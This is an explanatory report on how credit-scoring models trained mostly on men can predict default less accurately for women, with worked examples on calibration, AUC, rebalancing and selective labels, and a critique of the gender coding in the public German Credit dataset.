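# Gender bias in customer-data models: how training mostly on men affects predictions for women

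## How lenders predict default and how accuracy is measured for women and men

Credit scoring uses the records of past borrowers to estimate how likely a new applicant is to default, or fail to repay as agreed. Banks, card issuers and phone-app lenders use the estimates to decide whom to lend to, how much, and at what interest rate. Men outnumber women in many of these borrower records, and a model trained mostly on men may predict less accurately for women. Researchers can test for this, but they first have to decide how to measure accuracy. A model can rank women poorly by risk, or it can overestimate or underestimate their overall risk, and a lender's approval rates may not reveal either problem.

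### From past customers to a decision

A lender builds a credit model from the records of its existing customers, which make up the training sample. Each record holds what the lender knew when the customer applied (the inputs) and whether the customer later defaulted (the outcome).

Lenders traditionally predict default from income, existing debts, past late payments and years of credit history. App-based lenders use other data. *Algorithmic Bias, Financial Inclusion, and Gender* (Kelly and Mirpourian, 2024) found that the largest digital lenders collect a phone's location, hardware and software details, contacts, storage capacity and network connections. Each lender also sets its own definition of default. One may count a customer as a defaulter after 60 days overdue and another after 90, so default rates from two lenders are seldom directly comparable.

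A computer program then searches for the combination of inputs that best fits the recorded outcomes. In logistic regression, an old method that lenders still use widely, the program gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the sum *z* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose every applicant starts at −3, gains 0.8 for each late payment in the past year and loses 0.05 for each year of credit history. An applicant with two late payments and four years of history has a sum of −1.6, or a 17 per cent risk of default. With one late payment instead of two, the sum is −2.4 and the risk is 8 per cent. The program chooses the weights that make the outcomes in the training sample most probable, and it counts every customer's record equally unless someone instructs it otherwise. Newer methods replace the sum with hundreds of small if-then rules, but the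 steps before and after stay the same.

Lenders often convert the probability into a points score, and anyone with enough data on outcomes can convert it back. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) does this using public figures for a US credit score. For example, if 20 per cent of the people in a score band had "bad" outcomes, it assigns everyone in that band a repayment probability of 80 per cent.

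The last part is the cut-off, the highest risk the lender will accept. A loan of 1,000 dollars might earn the lender 90 dollars in interest if the customer repays and lose it 510 dollars, after whatever it recovers, if the customer defaults. The expected gain and loss balance at a default risk of 90 / (90 + 510), or 15 per cent. A lender that cares only about profit approves applicants below that figure, such as the one with a single late payment, and refuses those above it, such as the one with two.

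A model can fit its training data well and still fail on new people, so its builders need to test it on customers whose outcomes they know but whose records they kept out of training. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) follows this usual practice and reserves part of its data only for the final evaluation.

Most lenders train a single model, called a pooled model, on women and men together. A model is gender-blind if it does not receive the customer's gender as an input, and some countries require this by law. Altiorem's *Cracking the credit code* summarizes a report on lenders that score people using phone, payment and other unconventional data, and it describes most of their models as gender-neutral by design. Whoever checks a gender-blind model's accuracy for women still needs a record of which customers are women, even if no one else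 sees it.

### Who is in the training sample

The training sample includes only people who applied for credit, received it, and held it long enough to repay or default. People who never applied are missing. Applicants the lender refused are also missing, because nobody can observe whether they would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Many other people have too little credit history for a lender to judge. According to Altiorem's summary, three billion people worldwide lack the credit history they need to obtain finance.

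Women's presence in these samples depends first on how many women borrow. The broadest source is the World Bank's Global Findex, which surveyed adults in some 140 economies during 2024. *The Global Findex Database 2025* (Klapper, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 77 per cent of women and 81 per cent of men worldwide have an account with a bank, a similar institution or a mobile money provider. In low- and middle-income economies, 22 per cent of women and 26 per cent of men had borrowed formally in the past year, whether from a bank or similar lender, on a credit card or through mobile money. If those economies have equal numbers of women and men, women are about 46 per cent of their formal borrowers. Among account owners in these economies, 29 per cent of women and 33 per cent of men had borrowed formally. The survey did not ask about borrowing in most high-income economies.

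Banks' own records show a wider gap. *Financial Access Survey 2024 Highlights* (Beyene, Huayta-Zapata and colleagues, 2024) compiles reports from financial authorities for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It found that women were 83 per cent as likely as men to borrow from commercial banks in advanced economies and 61 per cent as likely in emerging ones. If we again assume equal populations, women make up about 45 per cent of bank borrowers in advanced economies and 38 per cent in emerging ones. Findex also counts card users and mobile money borrowers, and it groups countries differently, which probably explains some of the difference between its 46 per cent and the 38 per cent here.

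The difference is even larger in money terms, with women's loan balances at 46 per cent of men's worldwide, according to the IMF (2025). But a training sample is made up of customers rather than dollars, so the borrower figures are a better guide to the share of women in it.

Some places have no gender gap in account ownership. In East Asia and the Pacific, 83.5 per cent of women have an account, compared with 83.3 per cent of all adults, according to the World Bank's *The Little Data Book on Financial Inclusion* (2025). Klapper and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in India, Nepal or Sri Lanka, or on average in high-income economies, but found gaps of 20 percentage points in Bangladesh and 30 in Pakistan. Among account owners, women in East Asia and in the Middle East and North Africa were about as likely as men to borrow formally, while women in Türkiye were 21 points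 less likely. The borrowing result for the Middle East and North Africa deserves some caution because it covers only account owners, and women there are 15 points less likely than men to have an account.

Women sometimes use financial services more than men do. Fareed, Huayta-Zapata and colleagues (2025) report in *Financial Access Survey* that about 15 per cent of women in Argentina and 30 per cent in Brazil borrow from fintech lenders (firms that lend through electronic platforms), higher shares than among men in those countries. In the Philippines, 25 per cent of women and 22 per cent of men had a bank account in 2025, according to a central bank survey covered in the Daily Guardian's *BSP survey finds gains in youth, women's finance*.

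Women's share of loans and customers also varies between lenders. The IFC, the World Bank Group's arm for private business, collected figures from 186 institutions on loans to very small firms in 2024. Firms owned by women received 39 per cent of the money, or 32 per cent excluding eight Indian lenders. The Financial Alliance for Women's *Measuring the Value of the Female Economy 2025* reports that women were 45 per cent of customers in the same year at 53 institutions in a network for serving women, but lenders that join such a network are not typical. The type of data matters too. *Progress in closing the mobile money gender gap has stalled*, from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, reports that women in low- and middle-income countries were 36 per cent less likely than men to own a mobile money account in 2024, so a lender that scores people from mobile money records starts with that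 imbalance.

On average, women are a large minority of borrowers. Where they make up only a tenth or a fifth of a training sample, the more likely explanation is what the particular lender sells, whom it advertises to and whom it refused in the past.

### Ranking and level

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks customers by risk. It is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen customer who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

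In a hypothetical group of five women, two defaulted and three repaid. The model had put the defaulters' risks at 30 and 12 per cent, and the repayers' at 20, 8 and 5 per cent. Pairing each defaulter with each repayer gives six pairs. The defaulter at 30 per cent ranks above all three repayers, and the defaulter at 12 per cent ranks above all but the one at 20 per cent. The model has five of the six pairs in the right order, so its AUC for these women is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie would count as half a correct pair.

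To compare the sexes, researchers calculate one AUC from pairs of women and another from pairs of men. The estimate for the smaller group is less precise. If a test set contains 200 women, of whom 20 defaulted, an AUC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.13, by a standard approximation. With ten times as many women, the margin shrinks to about 0.04. In a small test set, a difference of a few hundredths between women and men can therefore be due to chance.

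*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) describes calibration as the requirement that estimated default rates align with observed ones. If a model gives each of 1,000 customers a 10 per cent risk of default, about 100 of them should default.

A model can pass this check for all customers combined but fail it for both sexes when men and women are checked separately. Suppose the model gives each of the 1,000 customers a 10 per cent risk of default. If 88 of the 800 men and 12 of the 200 women default, the total is 100, as predicted. But 11 per cent of the men and 6 per cent of the women default, so the model underestimates men's risk by one percentage point and overestimates women's by four.

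Averages can also hide errors within one sex. For example, a model might predict a 5 per cent risk for half the women, of whom 8 per cent default, and a 15 per cent risk for the other half, of whom 12 per cent default. The average prediction and the average outcome are both 10 per cent, but the model underestimates the risk for the first half and overestimates it for the second. Analysts therefore usually sort customers into bands of predicted risk and compare prediction with outcome in each. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* uses ten bands and reports the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between prediction and outcome, weighted by the number of customers in each band.

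Ranking and level need separate measures. Doubling every predicted risk in the example of the five women makes the predictions twice as high, but the order stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.83. Conversely, a model that gives every woman the women's average default rate has the right level on average but an AUC of 0.5, because all its predictions are the same. A wrong level is easier to fix than poor ranking. A lender can correct the level after training with a formula that shifts the probabilities and preserves their order. Because the order doesn't change, such a formula can't improve the ranking, which calls for better inputs, more data or a different model.

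Errors in the level of predicted risk hurt both lenders and borrowers. If the cut-off is 15 per cent, a lender will refuse a woman with a predicted risk of 16 per cent even if her true risk is 12 per cent. The lender gives up an expected profit of 18 dollars on the loan described earlier, and she goes without the credit.

### False refusals and false approvals

When a lender applies its cut-off, it may refuse someone who would have repaid (a false refusal) or approve someone who then defaults (a false approval). The false refusal rate is the share refused among applicants who would have repaid, and the false approval rate is the share approved among applicants who would default.

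Approval rates are much easier to obtain than either, and people often use them to test whether a model works equally well for women. Kelly and Mirpourian note that fairness between the sexes has dozens of definitions, including an equal chance of approval. Equal approval rates are a poor guide to accuracy, whatever their merits as a standard of fairness. The table shows one lender with 100 male applicants and two different hypothetical groups of 100 female applicants.

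| Applicants | Would default | Approved | False refusals | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 20 | 76 | 8 of 80 (10%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| 100 women, group A | 20 | 76 | 16 of 80 (20%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| 100 women, group B | 10 | 83 | 9 of 90 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

The women in group A have the same approval rate and underlying risk as the men, but the lender refuses twice as many women who would have repaid and approves three times as many who go on to default. Its choices among these women are little better than chance. The women in group B have a higher approval rate than the men because fewer of them would default, and the lender's error rates are the same for these women and the men.

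Error rates are also an imperfect measure of accuracy because they depend on the lender's cut-off. If 100 women each have a true default risk of 16 per cent and a model predicts exactly that, a lender with a 15 per cent cut-off refuses all of them, although about 84 would have repaid. A higher false refusal rate for women may therefore arise because the model predicts less accurately for them or because more women have risks just above the cut-off. Lenders need to check AUC and calibration to tell which.

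False refusals are also hard to count in practice. A false approval appears in the lender's records as an unpaid loan, but a false refusal doesn't appear at all because the applicant never had a loan to repay. Researchers usually estimate false refusals by applying a cut-off to people who did receive credit and counting the good customers it would have refused, so the count covers only people whom some lender had already approved.

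## Why a mostly male sample can make predictions for women worse

When women are a small part of the training sample, the model mainly fits the patterns that hold for men and has few records from which to estimate patterns specific to women. Including more women would ease both problems. Even with equal numbers, predictions for women could still be poor, because their credit files may carry less information about risk and because a gender-blind model can't represent a link between an input and default that differs by gender. Selective labels worsen predictions further, because a lender that refuses many women doesn't find out whether they would have repaid, so it has fewer women's records to train on and lacks the evidence that it was wrong to refuse them.

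A hypothetical example helps separate these causes. A lender has 10,000 past customers, 14 per cent of them women, and the only thing it knows about each applicant is whether their credit file is short (say, under two years of history) or long.

| Past customers | Number | Defaulted | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, short file | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| Men, long file | 6,600 | 330 | 5% |
| Women, short file | 800 | 64 | 8% |
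| Women, long file | 600 | 30 | 5% |

Men and women with long credit files carry the same risk, but among people with short files, men are much riskier than women. Many of these women may have run a household for years on accounts in a husband's name, so their short files have little to do with how they handle money.

A model trained on men and women together, without using gender, has to predict the same risk for everyone with a short file. The best-fitting prediction is the default rate among all short-file customers, (400 + 64) / (2,000 + 800), or 16.6 per cent. That is about twice the women's true rate of 8 per cent and 3.4 points below the men's 20 per cent. For customers with long files, the model predicts 5 per cent, which is correct for both men and women.

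### The model fits the average customer

A training program measures how far each prediction is from what the customer actually did, a quantity called the loss, and looks for the model with the lowest average loss over the whole sample. If women's share of the sample is *w*, then

average loss = (1 − *w*) × men's average loss + *w* × women's average loss

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) write the average this way for any number of groups. At the invented lender, women's weight *w* is 0.14 and men's is 0.86, so a cut in men's average loss lowers the overall average about six times as much as an equal cut in women's. The program therefore counts a change as an improvement if it raises women's average loss by five units and lowers men's by one, because that adds 0.70 (0.14 × 5) to the overall average and subtracts 0.86.

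The same weights apply at every step of training. Many programs start with a rough model and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring for English language learners, finds that a small group has little influence on that direction because its influence is scaled by its share of the data. Kelly and Mirpourian likewise expect that if a digital lender trains on all its customers in a market where more men than women own smartphones, its algorithm will rely more on men's data.

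Women's share of similar customers matters as well as their share of the whole sample. Women are only 14 per cent of the invented lender's customers but two-sevenths of those with short files, so the predicted risk for short files is 5/7 × 20 + 2/7 × 8, or 16.6 per cent. If the sample had contained only 50 women with short files, the predicted risk would have been 19.7 per cent.

### What rebalancing changes

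A lender can instruct the program to give women and men equal total weight. The invented lender has 8,600 men and 1,400 women, so it gives each woman's record a weight of 8,600 / 1,400, or 6.14. The 800 women with short files now count as 4,914, and their 64 defaults count as 393. With the 2,000 men with short files and their 400 defaults included, the predicted risk for a short file becomes (400 + 393) / (2,000 + 4,914), or 11.5 per cent.

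Rebalancing improves predictions for women considerably but makes them worse for men. Before rebalancing, the model overestimated risk by 8.6 points for short-file women and underestimated it by 3.4 points for short-file men. Afterwards, the errors were 3.5 points for the women and 8.5 for the men.

Suppose the lender earns 72 dollars on each repaid loan and loses 528 dollars on each default, so it breaks even at a default risk of 12 per cent. It refuses everyone with a short file under the original model and accepts them all under the rebalanced one. Each short-file woman brings an expected profit of 24 dollars, or 19,200 dollars for all 800 women. Each short-file man brings an expected loss of 48 dollars, or 96,000 dollars for all 2,000 men, of whom 400 default. The women are better off with the rebalanced model, but a lender looking only at total profit would go back to the original.

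*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Compared with the model that has the lowest average loss in the population, any other model of the same type that changes the groups' losses must be worse for at least one group. If it were better for one group and no worse for the other, its average loss would be lower than the minimum, which is impossible. The proof compares models within one family, so it doesn't rule out gains for both sexes from better inputs or a more flexible model. It also assumes that the lender has found the best model for the population, whereas a real lender has only a sample. The size of the trade-off in practice has to be measured on real credit data.

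### One prediction for two patterns

Rebalancing moved the error from women to men but couldn't remove it, because the model still had to give one figure to two groups with different default rates. The error would remain even if the lender had as many women as men, since women's share of the sample affects only how the error is split between the two groups. A model that could use gender freely would predict 20 per cent for short-file men, 8 per cent for short-file women and 5 per cent for everyone else, even with women making up 14 per cent of the sample.

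Adding gender to the inputs is not quite enough. In a logistic regression, a single weight for gender shifts the sum for every woman by the same amount. Fitted to the invented sample, such a model predicts a risk of 9.9 per cent for short-file women, which is much better, but 2.5 per cent for long-file women, half their true rate. To get both right, the model needs another term that applies only to women with short files, called an interaction. Methods built from if-then rules can find such combinations without anyone specifying them.

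A gender-blind model can sometimes use proxies to partly compensate for the missing gender variable. If women with short credit files tended to hold a different mix of accounts from men with short files, a flexible model could use that mix to separate them. In *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) suggest that simple models may be too rigid to fit groups for whom the same input has different meanings. Flexible models, however, can reconstruct a protected trait from many inputs, and if past decisions in the data were discriminatory, they can reproduce the discrimination more precisely. The paper also notes evidence that advanced methods don't necessarily do better than simple ones on traditional credit data, so rigidity may not be the main problem with such data.

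There is some evidence that the same input can mean different things for women and men. The gender-blind model in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* overestimated women's risk, as this mechanism would predict. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026), a low level of education pushed the model towards predicting default more strongly for men than for women. Blascak and Tranfaglia (2025), in *Gender Differences in Credit Card Limits*, studied Americans who had applied for a mortgage alone and found that men's total card limits were about 1,300 dollars higher than women's. They attribute 87 per cent of that gap to the same observed characteristics having different effects for women and men. Neither the education result nor the card result is direct evidence about who defaults, because the first concerns a model's predictions and the second concerns how much credit people have.

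### Too few women to estimate a pattern

Even if the lender may use gender, it needs data on enough women to estimate their default rate reliably. The standard error of a default rate *p* estimated from *n* customers is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). For 50 short-file women with a true rate of 8 per cent, it is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 50), or 3.8 percentage points. About one in ten such samples would contain seven or more defaults, which would put the estimate above the 12 per cent cut-off and lead the lender to refuse a profitable group. With 800 women, the standard error is about one percentage point.

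This problem depends on the number of women in the data, and their share matters only because it affects that number. A bank with a million past customers, 5 per cent of them women, has 50,000 women's records and can estimate most patterns among women precisely. But its pooled model is trained to minimise an average error in which predictions for women count for only 5 per cent, so it may make little use of those records.

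Having few women in the sample reduces accuracy more when a model has many inputs. Dividing 1,400 women by file length leaves hundreds in each group, but dividing them further by occupation, region and type of phone soon leaves only a handful. Rebalancing the sample doesn't add the missing information, and it can make the estimates less stable. To balance 100 women against 9,900 men, each woman's record gets a weight of 99, so one woman's unexpected default affects the model as much as 99 men's would. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, giving small groups more weight could help, but the composition of the sample had the most consistent effect on accuracy.

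The model's builders also tend to make choices that suit men. They compare inputs and settings by average accuracy on customers kept out of training, and Kumar and colleagues point out that such averages depend largely on the majority. Some of the lenders that Kelly and Mirpourian interviewed had at some point found it useful to know how many hours a day a borrower spent at his business. Suppose this input reduces the average prediction error by one unit for men but raises it by three for women, more of whom work from home. In a test group that is 14 per cent women, the average error still falls by 0.86 − 0.42, or 0.44 units, so the builders keep the input. Separate results for women would reveal the problem if the test group contained enough of them.

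### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to sort these causes. They split a group's expected error into three parts:

group error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible predictions from the available inputs. Bias, in this technical sense, measures how far the model's typical prediction is from the best one. Variance measures how much the prediction would change if the lender had drawn a different training sample. Additional inputs reduce noise, a more suitable model reduces bias, and more records reduce variance.

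If we measure loss as the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), we can calculate the split for short-file women at the invented lender. The noise is 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.0736. The pooled model's bias is (0.166 − 0.08)², or about 0.0073. The table compares that model with the women's own default rate, for the actual sample and for one with only 50 short-file women.

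| Source of the prediction | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, 800 short-file women | 0.0736 | 0.0073 | 0.0000 | 0.0810 |
| Women's own rate, 800 women | 0.0736 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0737 |
| Pooled model, 50 short-file women | 0.0736 | 0.0137 | 0.0001 | 0.0874 |
| Women's own rate, 50 women | 0.0736 | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.0751 |

Records from even 50 women give a better estimate of their risk than the pooled model does, because their default rate is so different from the men's. If their true rate were 18 per cent, the pooled model would do better, since its figure would be off by only two points, while an estimate from 50 women would have a standard error of more than five. Men's records help to predict women's behaviour when the two sexes behave alike. In preliminary tests on other kinds of data, Chen and colleagues found that training a separate model for each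 group raised the error rates of both, because neither model could learn from the other group's records. Whether separate models work better for a lender therefore depends on how many female customers it has and how much they differ from the male ones.

Rolf and colleagues propose a formula that captures this trade-off. For a group *g* with *n*<sub>g</sub> records in a sample of *n*, they approximate the error as

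error ≈ σ² / *n*<sub>g</sub><sup>p</sup> + τ² / *n*<sup>q</sup> + δ

where σ, τ and δ can differ between groups. The first term shrinks as the group's own records increase, the second shrinks with records of any kind, and δ is the part that no amount of similar data will remove. If σ is small for women, additional men are nearly as useful as additional women. If it is large, they are not.

Even if a lender cares only about overall accuracy, the formula implies that its best sample contains a larger share of a minority group than the population does. This is because the first few hundred records from a group reduce its error much more than later ones do. When the groups have the same σ and *p* is 1, the ideal number of records from each group is proportional to the square root of its population share. If women are 14 per cent of the population, they should make up 0.374 / (0.374 + 0.927),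 or about 29 per cent, of the sample.

According to *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026), a group's error falls roughly in proportion to 1 / *n*<sub>g</sub>, where *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of training records from that group, if the model family contains a perfect rule for every group. Without such a rule, earlier work gives the slower rate of 1 / √*n*<sub>g</sub>. Nobody can predict default perfectly, so the slower rate is the better guide for lenders. It implies that halving the avoidable part of women's error takes about four times as many women in the training data.

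Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a single model that serves two groups, with lending as one example. They distinguish the weight a lender places on a group's errors from the group's share of the sample, which determines how much information the lender has about it. Rebalancing changes only the weight. They also show that a limited sample can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, even if the overall loss barely changes. They recommend collecting repayment records from similar numbers of borrowers in each group when the characteristics that predict default differ markedly between the groups and the lender can't learn about its applicants from other sources. Their main results are for linear models, but they find the same pattern in an extension covering logistic regression.

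Experiments outside credit suggest that a group's share of the training data often matters less than one would expect. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained existing image and text models on sets of equal size, varying one group's share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. For some groups, accuracy was the same whether the set contained only their records or none of them. For others it depended on their share, and a model for detecting skin lesions was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source when the set included none from that source. A group's scarcity in the original data did not predict whether it would benefit from a larger share. The researchers argue that share matters when the model represents a group's records very differently from everyone else's. Their models are unlike most credit models, so the effect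 sizes don't carry over, but the same condition makes sense for lending. If a short file had meant the same thing for women and men at the invented lender, the pooled model would have been right for both at any share.

### When women's files carry less information

The invented lender's model also ranks women by risk less accurately than it ranks men, and the cause differs from that of the errors in the level of predicted risk. Among the women, 64 defaulters and 736 repayers have short files, and 30 defaulters and 570 repayers have long ones. Pairing each of the 94 defaulters with each of the 1,306 repayers gives 122,764 pairs. The model correctly ranks the defaulter as riskier in the 64 × 570, or 36,480, pairs where the defaulter has a short file and the repayer has a long one. In another 64,204 pairs, both customers have the same type of file, so they tie and the pair counts as half. The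 AUC for women is therefore (36,480 + 32,102) / 122,764, or 0.56. The same calculation for men gives 0.67.

Rebalancing leaves both figures unchanged. It lowers the predicted risk for short files from 16.6 to 11.5 per cent, but that is still above the 5 per cent for long files, so the applicants' ranking stays the same. A model trained only on women would predict 8 and 5 per cent and produce the same ranking. File length is less informative about women because their risk is 8 per cent with a short file and 5 per cent with a long one, compared with 20 and 5 per cent for men. More data on file length would not change that. The lender would need another input, such as rent payments or bank-account cash flow. Kumar and colleagues cite research by FinRegLab, which found that cash-flow data helped to predict credit risk in every demographic group it examined.

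A lender might know less about women where their credit files are thinner than men's, but women's files are not thinner everywhere. The Federal Reserve (2018) cites a study by the credit bureau Experian suggesting that American women have more open credit card accounts than men on average. A long file can also be uninformative if it omits what matters for a particular group, such as the loans a woman repaid jointly under her husband's name.

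A low overall error doesn't show that a model has good information about women. At the invented lender, the noise averages 0.062 for women and 0.074 for men because fewer women default, yet the model ranks women worse. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Their model, which did not receive gender as an input, made fewer errors overall for women, but it missed 45 per cent of high-earning women and 39 per cent of high-earning men. Among managers and executives, the figures were 41 per cent for women and 16 per cent for men. The researchers suggest that the inputs may explain managers' pay better for men, and that more detailed job categories could help.

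They then varied the size of the training sample. The gap between women and men in how often the model missed high earners shrank by 40 per cent as the sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, which suggests that variance caused part of the gap. They estimated that a gap of about four points would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. In a test on book reviews, the squared error was 0.36 for books by women and 0.22 for books by men, and their results suggested that collecting more reviews for the less represented gender might close the gap entirely. So scarcity may explain nearly all of a gap in one dataset and only part of it in another. A lender can find out by training on samples of different sizes and tracking how the error for women changes.

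Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between women and men, a model can give the two groups equal expected errors only with more information or by making predictions worse than necessary. For example, a lender could make its predictions for men as poor as those for women, but that wouldn't help any woman get a loan.

### Applicants whose repayment nobody sees

All these errors can persist from one model to the next because of selective labels, meaning that a lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approves. With the original model and a 12 per cent cut-off, the invented lender refuses everyone with a short file. If its next 10,000 applicants resemble its past customers, it approves 6,600 men and 600 women. Women's share of the new training sample falls from 14 to 8 per cent because a larger share of women than men have short files. The new sample includes no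 women with short files.

The lender's own checks won't reveal the mistake. Among approved customers, 5 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men default, just as the model predicted, so the model looks calibrated for both. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove for three common measures of fairness that equal results among approved applicants do not guarantee equal results among all applicants.

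Kumar and colleagues report that lenders usually try to fill in these missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. The results depend on the model used to fill them in. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the gap a lender measures this way equals the true gap plus an error term. The error term is women's refusal rate multiplied by the prediction error for refused women, minus the same product for men.

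At the invented lender, the error term is large enough to make women look less likely to repay than men, when they are actually more likely to. If every applicant received a loan, 93.3 per cent of the women and 91.5 per cent of the men would repay. The lender refuses 57 per cent of the women, and its model underestimates the repayment rate of those it refuses by 8.6 points. It refuses 23 per cent of the men and overestimates the rate for those refused by 3.4 points. When the lender uses the model's predictions to fill in the missing outcomes, it concludes that 88.4 per cent of the women and 92.3 per cent of the men would repay. If it retrained on these figures, the new model would learn from the old model's errors.

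Past discrimination can also make women look safer than they are. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, consider decision-makers who hold one group to a stricter standard and use information that never enters the records. For example, 100 women and 100 men might have identical files. In each group, 50 people have steady work and a 4 per cent risk of default, and the other 50 have no steady work and a 16 per cent risk. A loan officer learns about their work in an interview but doesn't record it, then approves all the men and only the women with steady work. The records show a default rate of 10 per cent for men and 4 per cent for women. A model that uses gender would predict 4 per cent for all women with such files, although their true average is 10 per cent. A model that doesn't use gender would predict 8 per cent for everyone.

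Rambachan and Roth call this effect bias reversal. It depends on how the lender trains its model. If the lender trains the model to imitate the officer's decisions, or records every refused applicant as a defaulter, the model reproduces the officer's bias against women. Their result also does not account for the uncertainty of small samples, which matters when a lender has approved few women.

The most direct way to learn about refused applicants is to approve some of them. Valdrighi and colleagues build this kind of exploration into their training method. In partly simulated tests, it came close to the fairness and performance of a system that had access to every applicant's outcome. The invented lender could randomly approve one in 20 of the short-file applicants it would normally refuse, or 100 men and 40 women, at an expected cost of 3,840 dollars on the loan terms above. About 20 of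 the men and three of the women would default. An estimate from 40 women has a standard error of more than four percentage points, so the lender would probably need several rounds to be confident that the women's risk was below its cut-off. A gender-blind model retrained on all 140 loans would still estimate the risk of a short file at about 16.6 per cent. The lender would have evidence that it was refusing women who would repay, but its model couldn't distinguish them from the men without gender or some other informative input.

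## The German credit data: a public test set with 310 women and 690 men

Banks rarely publish their customers' records, so researchers often test credit models on the same public file, German Credit. It contains 1,000 loans, 310 recorded as women's and 690 as men's, and many studies of gender fairness rely on it. Most of their comparisons between women and men are unreliable because the documentation of the gender field was wrong, and nobody can now tell which borrowers were women. Even with correct labels, 310 women would be too few to measure a modest difference in accuracy.

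### Where the loans came from

A regional bank in southern Germany made the loans between 1973 and 1975. Hans Hofmann of the University of Hamburg supplied the file, according to OpenML's *German Credit data* (2014), and a data archive at the University of California, Irvine (UCI) released it in 1994. The file has 20 inputs for each loan, including the amount, the purpose, and the borrower's savings, job and repayment history. It also records whether the borrower paid every instalment on time, which is a stricter standard than counting only payments 60 or 90 days overdue as failures.

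*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris et al., 2022) surveyed some 200 datasets used in fairness research. German Credit was the third most popular, with 35 uses in the papers the survey covered, as *Representation Fidelity* (2026) notes. Fabris et al. see one real advantage in it, that it records an actual bank's lending. But it includes only people the bank lent to, so it has the selective labels problem, and whoever compiled it deliberately included a far higher share of defaulters than the bank really had.

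*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) reports that 109 of the 310 people recorded as women defaulted (35.16 per cent), compared with 191 of the 690 recorded as men (27.68 per cent). The gap of 7.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 6.3 points, so it is probably not due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

The extra defaulters also inflate the default rates for both women and men. If 5 per cent of the bank's borrowers had defaulted, the same records would imply rates of about 6.2 per cent for the recorded women and 4.5 per cent for the recorded men, a gap of less than two points. A model trained on the file will therefore be poorly calibrated and greatly overestimate real customers' risk of default. The extra defaulters don't distort AUC, because it compares defaulters with repayers regardless of how many there are of each.

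### Who the 310 women are

The file has no separate field for gender. One field combines it with marital status, and the original documentation, of which WU Vienna has a copy, lists five codes:

1. divorced or separated men
2. divorced, separated or married women
3. single men
4. married or widowed men
5. single women

No loan carries code 5, so the 310 recorded women are simply the loans with code 2.

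In 2019 Ulrike Grömping, a statistician at Beuth University of Applied Sciences in Berlin, compared the file with older German sources and found serious errors in this documentation. The UCI Machine Learning Repository hosts her corrected version as *South German Credit* (2019). According to its notes, code 2 covers single men as well as women who were not single, so sex "cannot be recovered" from the field. Fabris and colleagues point out that the old documentation also reversed the codes for foreign workers, which made it look as if fewer than 5 per cent of this German bank's borrowers were German.

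An unknown number of the 310 recorded women are therefore men. Some of the 690 recorded men are probably women too. Code 2 doesn't cover single women, so if the bank lent to any, their loans must have one of the three codes that the old documentation reserves for men.

The error could reverse the comparison of default rates. Suppose half of the 310 people recorded as women were single men, and 70 of those 155 men defaulted. Then 39 of the 155 actual women defaulted, or 25 per cent, which is lower than the rate for the recorded men. Hurlin and colleagues found that the recorded women tended to be younger than the recorded men, with shorter employment and lower rates of home ownership. Those differences could reflect the position of women in the 1970s, but a group containing many single men might show the same differences.

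Fabris and colleagues call experiments that extract sex from these data "noisy at best". That seems right for any claim about women, including claims that a model is less accurate for them or that a correction helps them. Some of the research still supports a weaker claim. A method that equalises error rates between the 310 and the 690 does so for two groups of borrowers, although neither group consists of one sex.

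### Use since the correction

Many researchers still use the old coding. Two years after Grömping's correction, *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy et al., 2021) split the combined field into separate columns for sex and marital status. In *I think this is fair* (2025), members of the public chose fairness standards for a credit model, and gender, taken from this field, was one of the traits they could protect. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) develops tests for small groups and tries them on the file's recorded women and men. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) merges the marital categories into "male" and "female". *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) selects sex as the protected trait because European and German law forbid sex discrimination. Other recent papers, such as *FairContrast* (2025) and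 *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), compare age groups instead, which avoids the problem.

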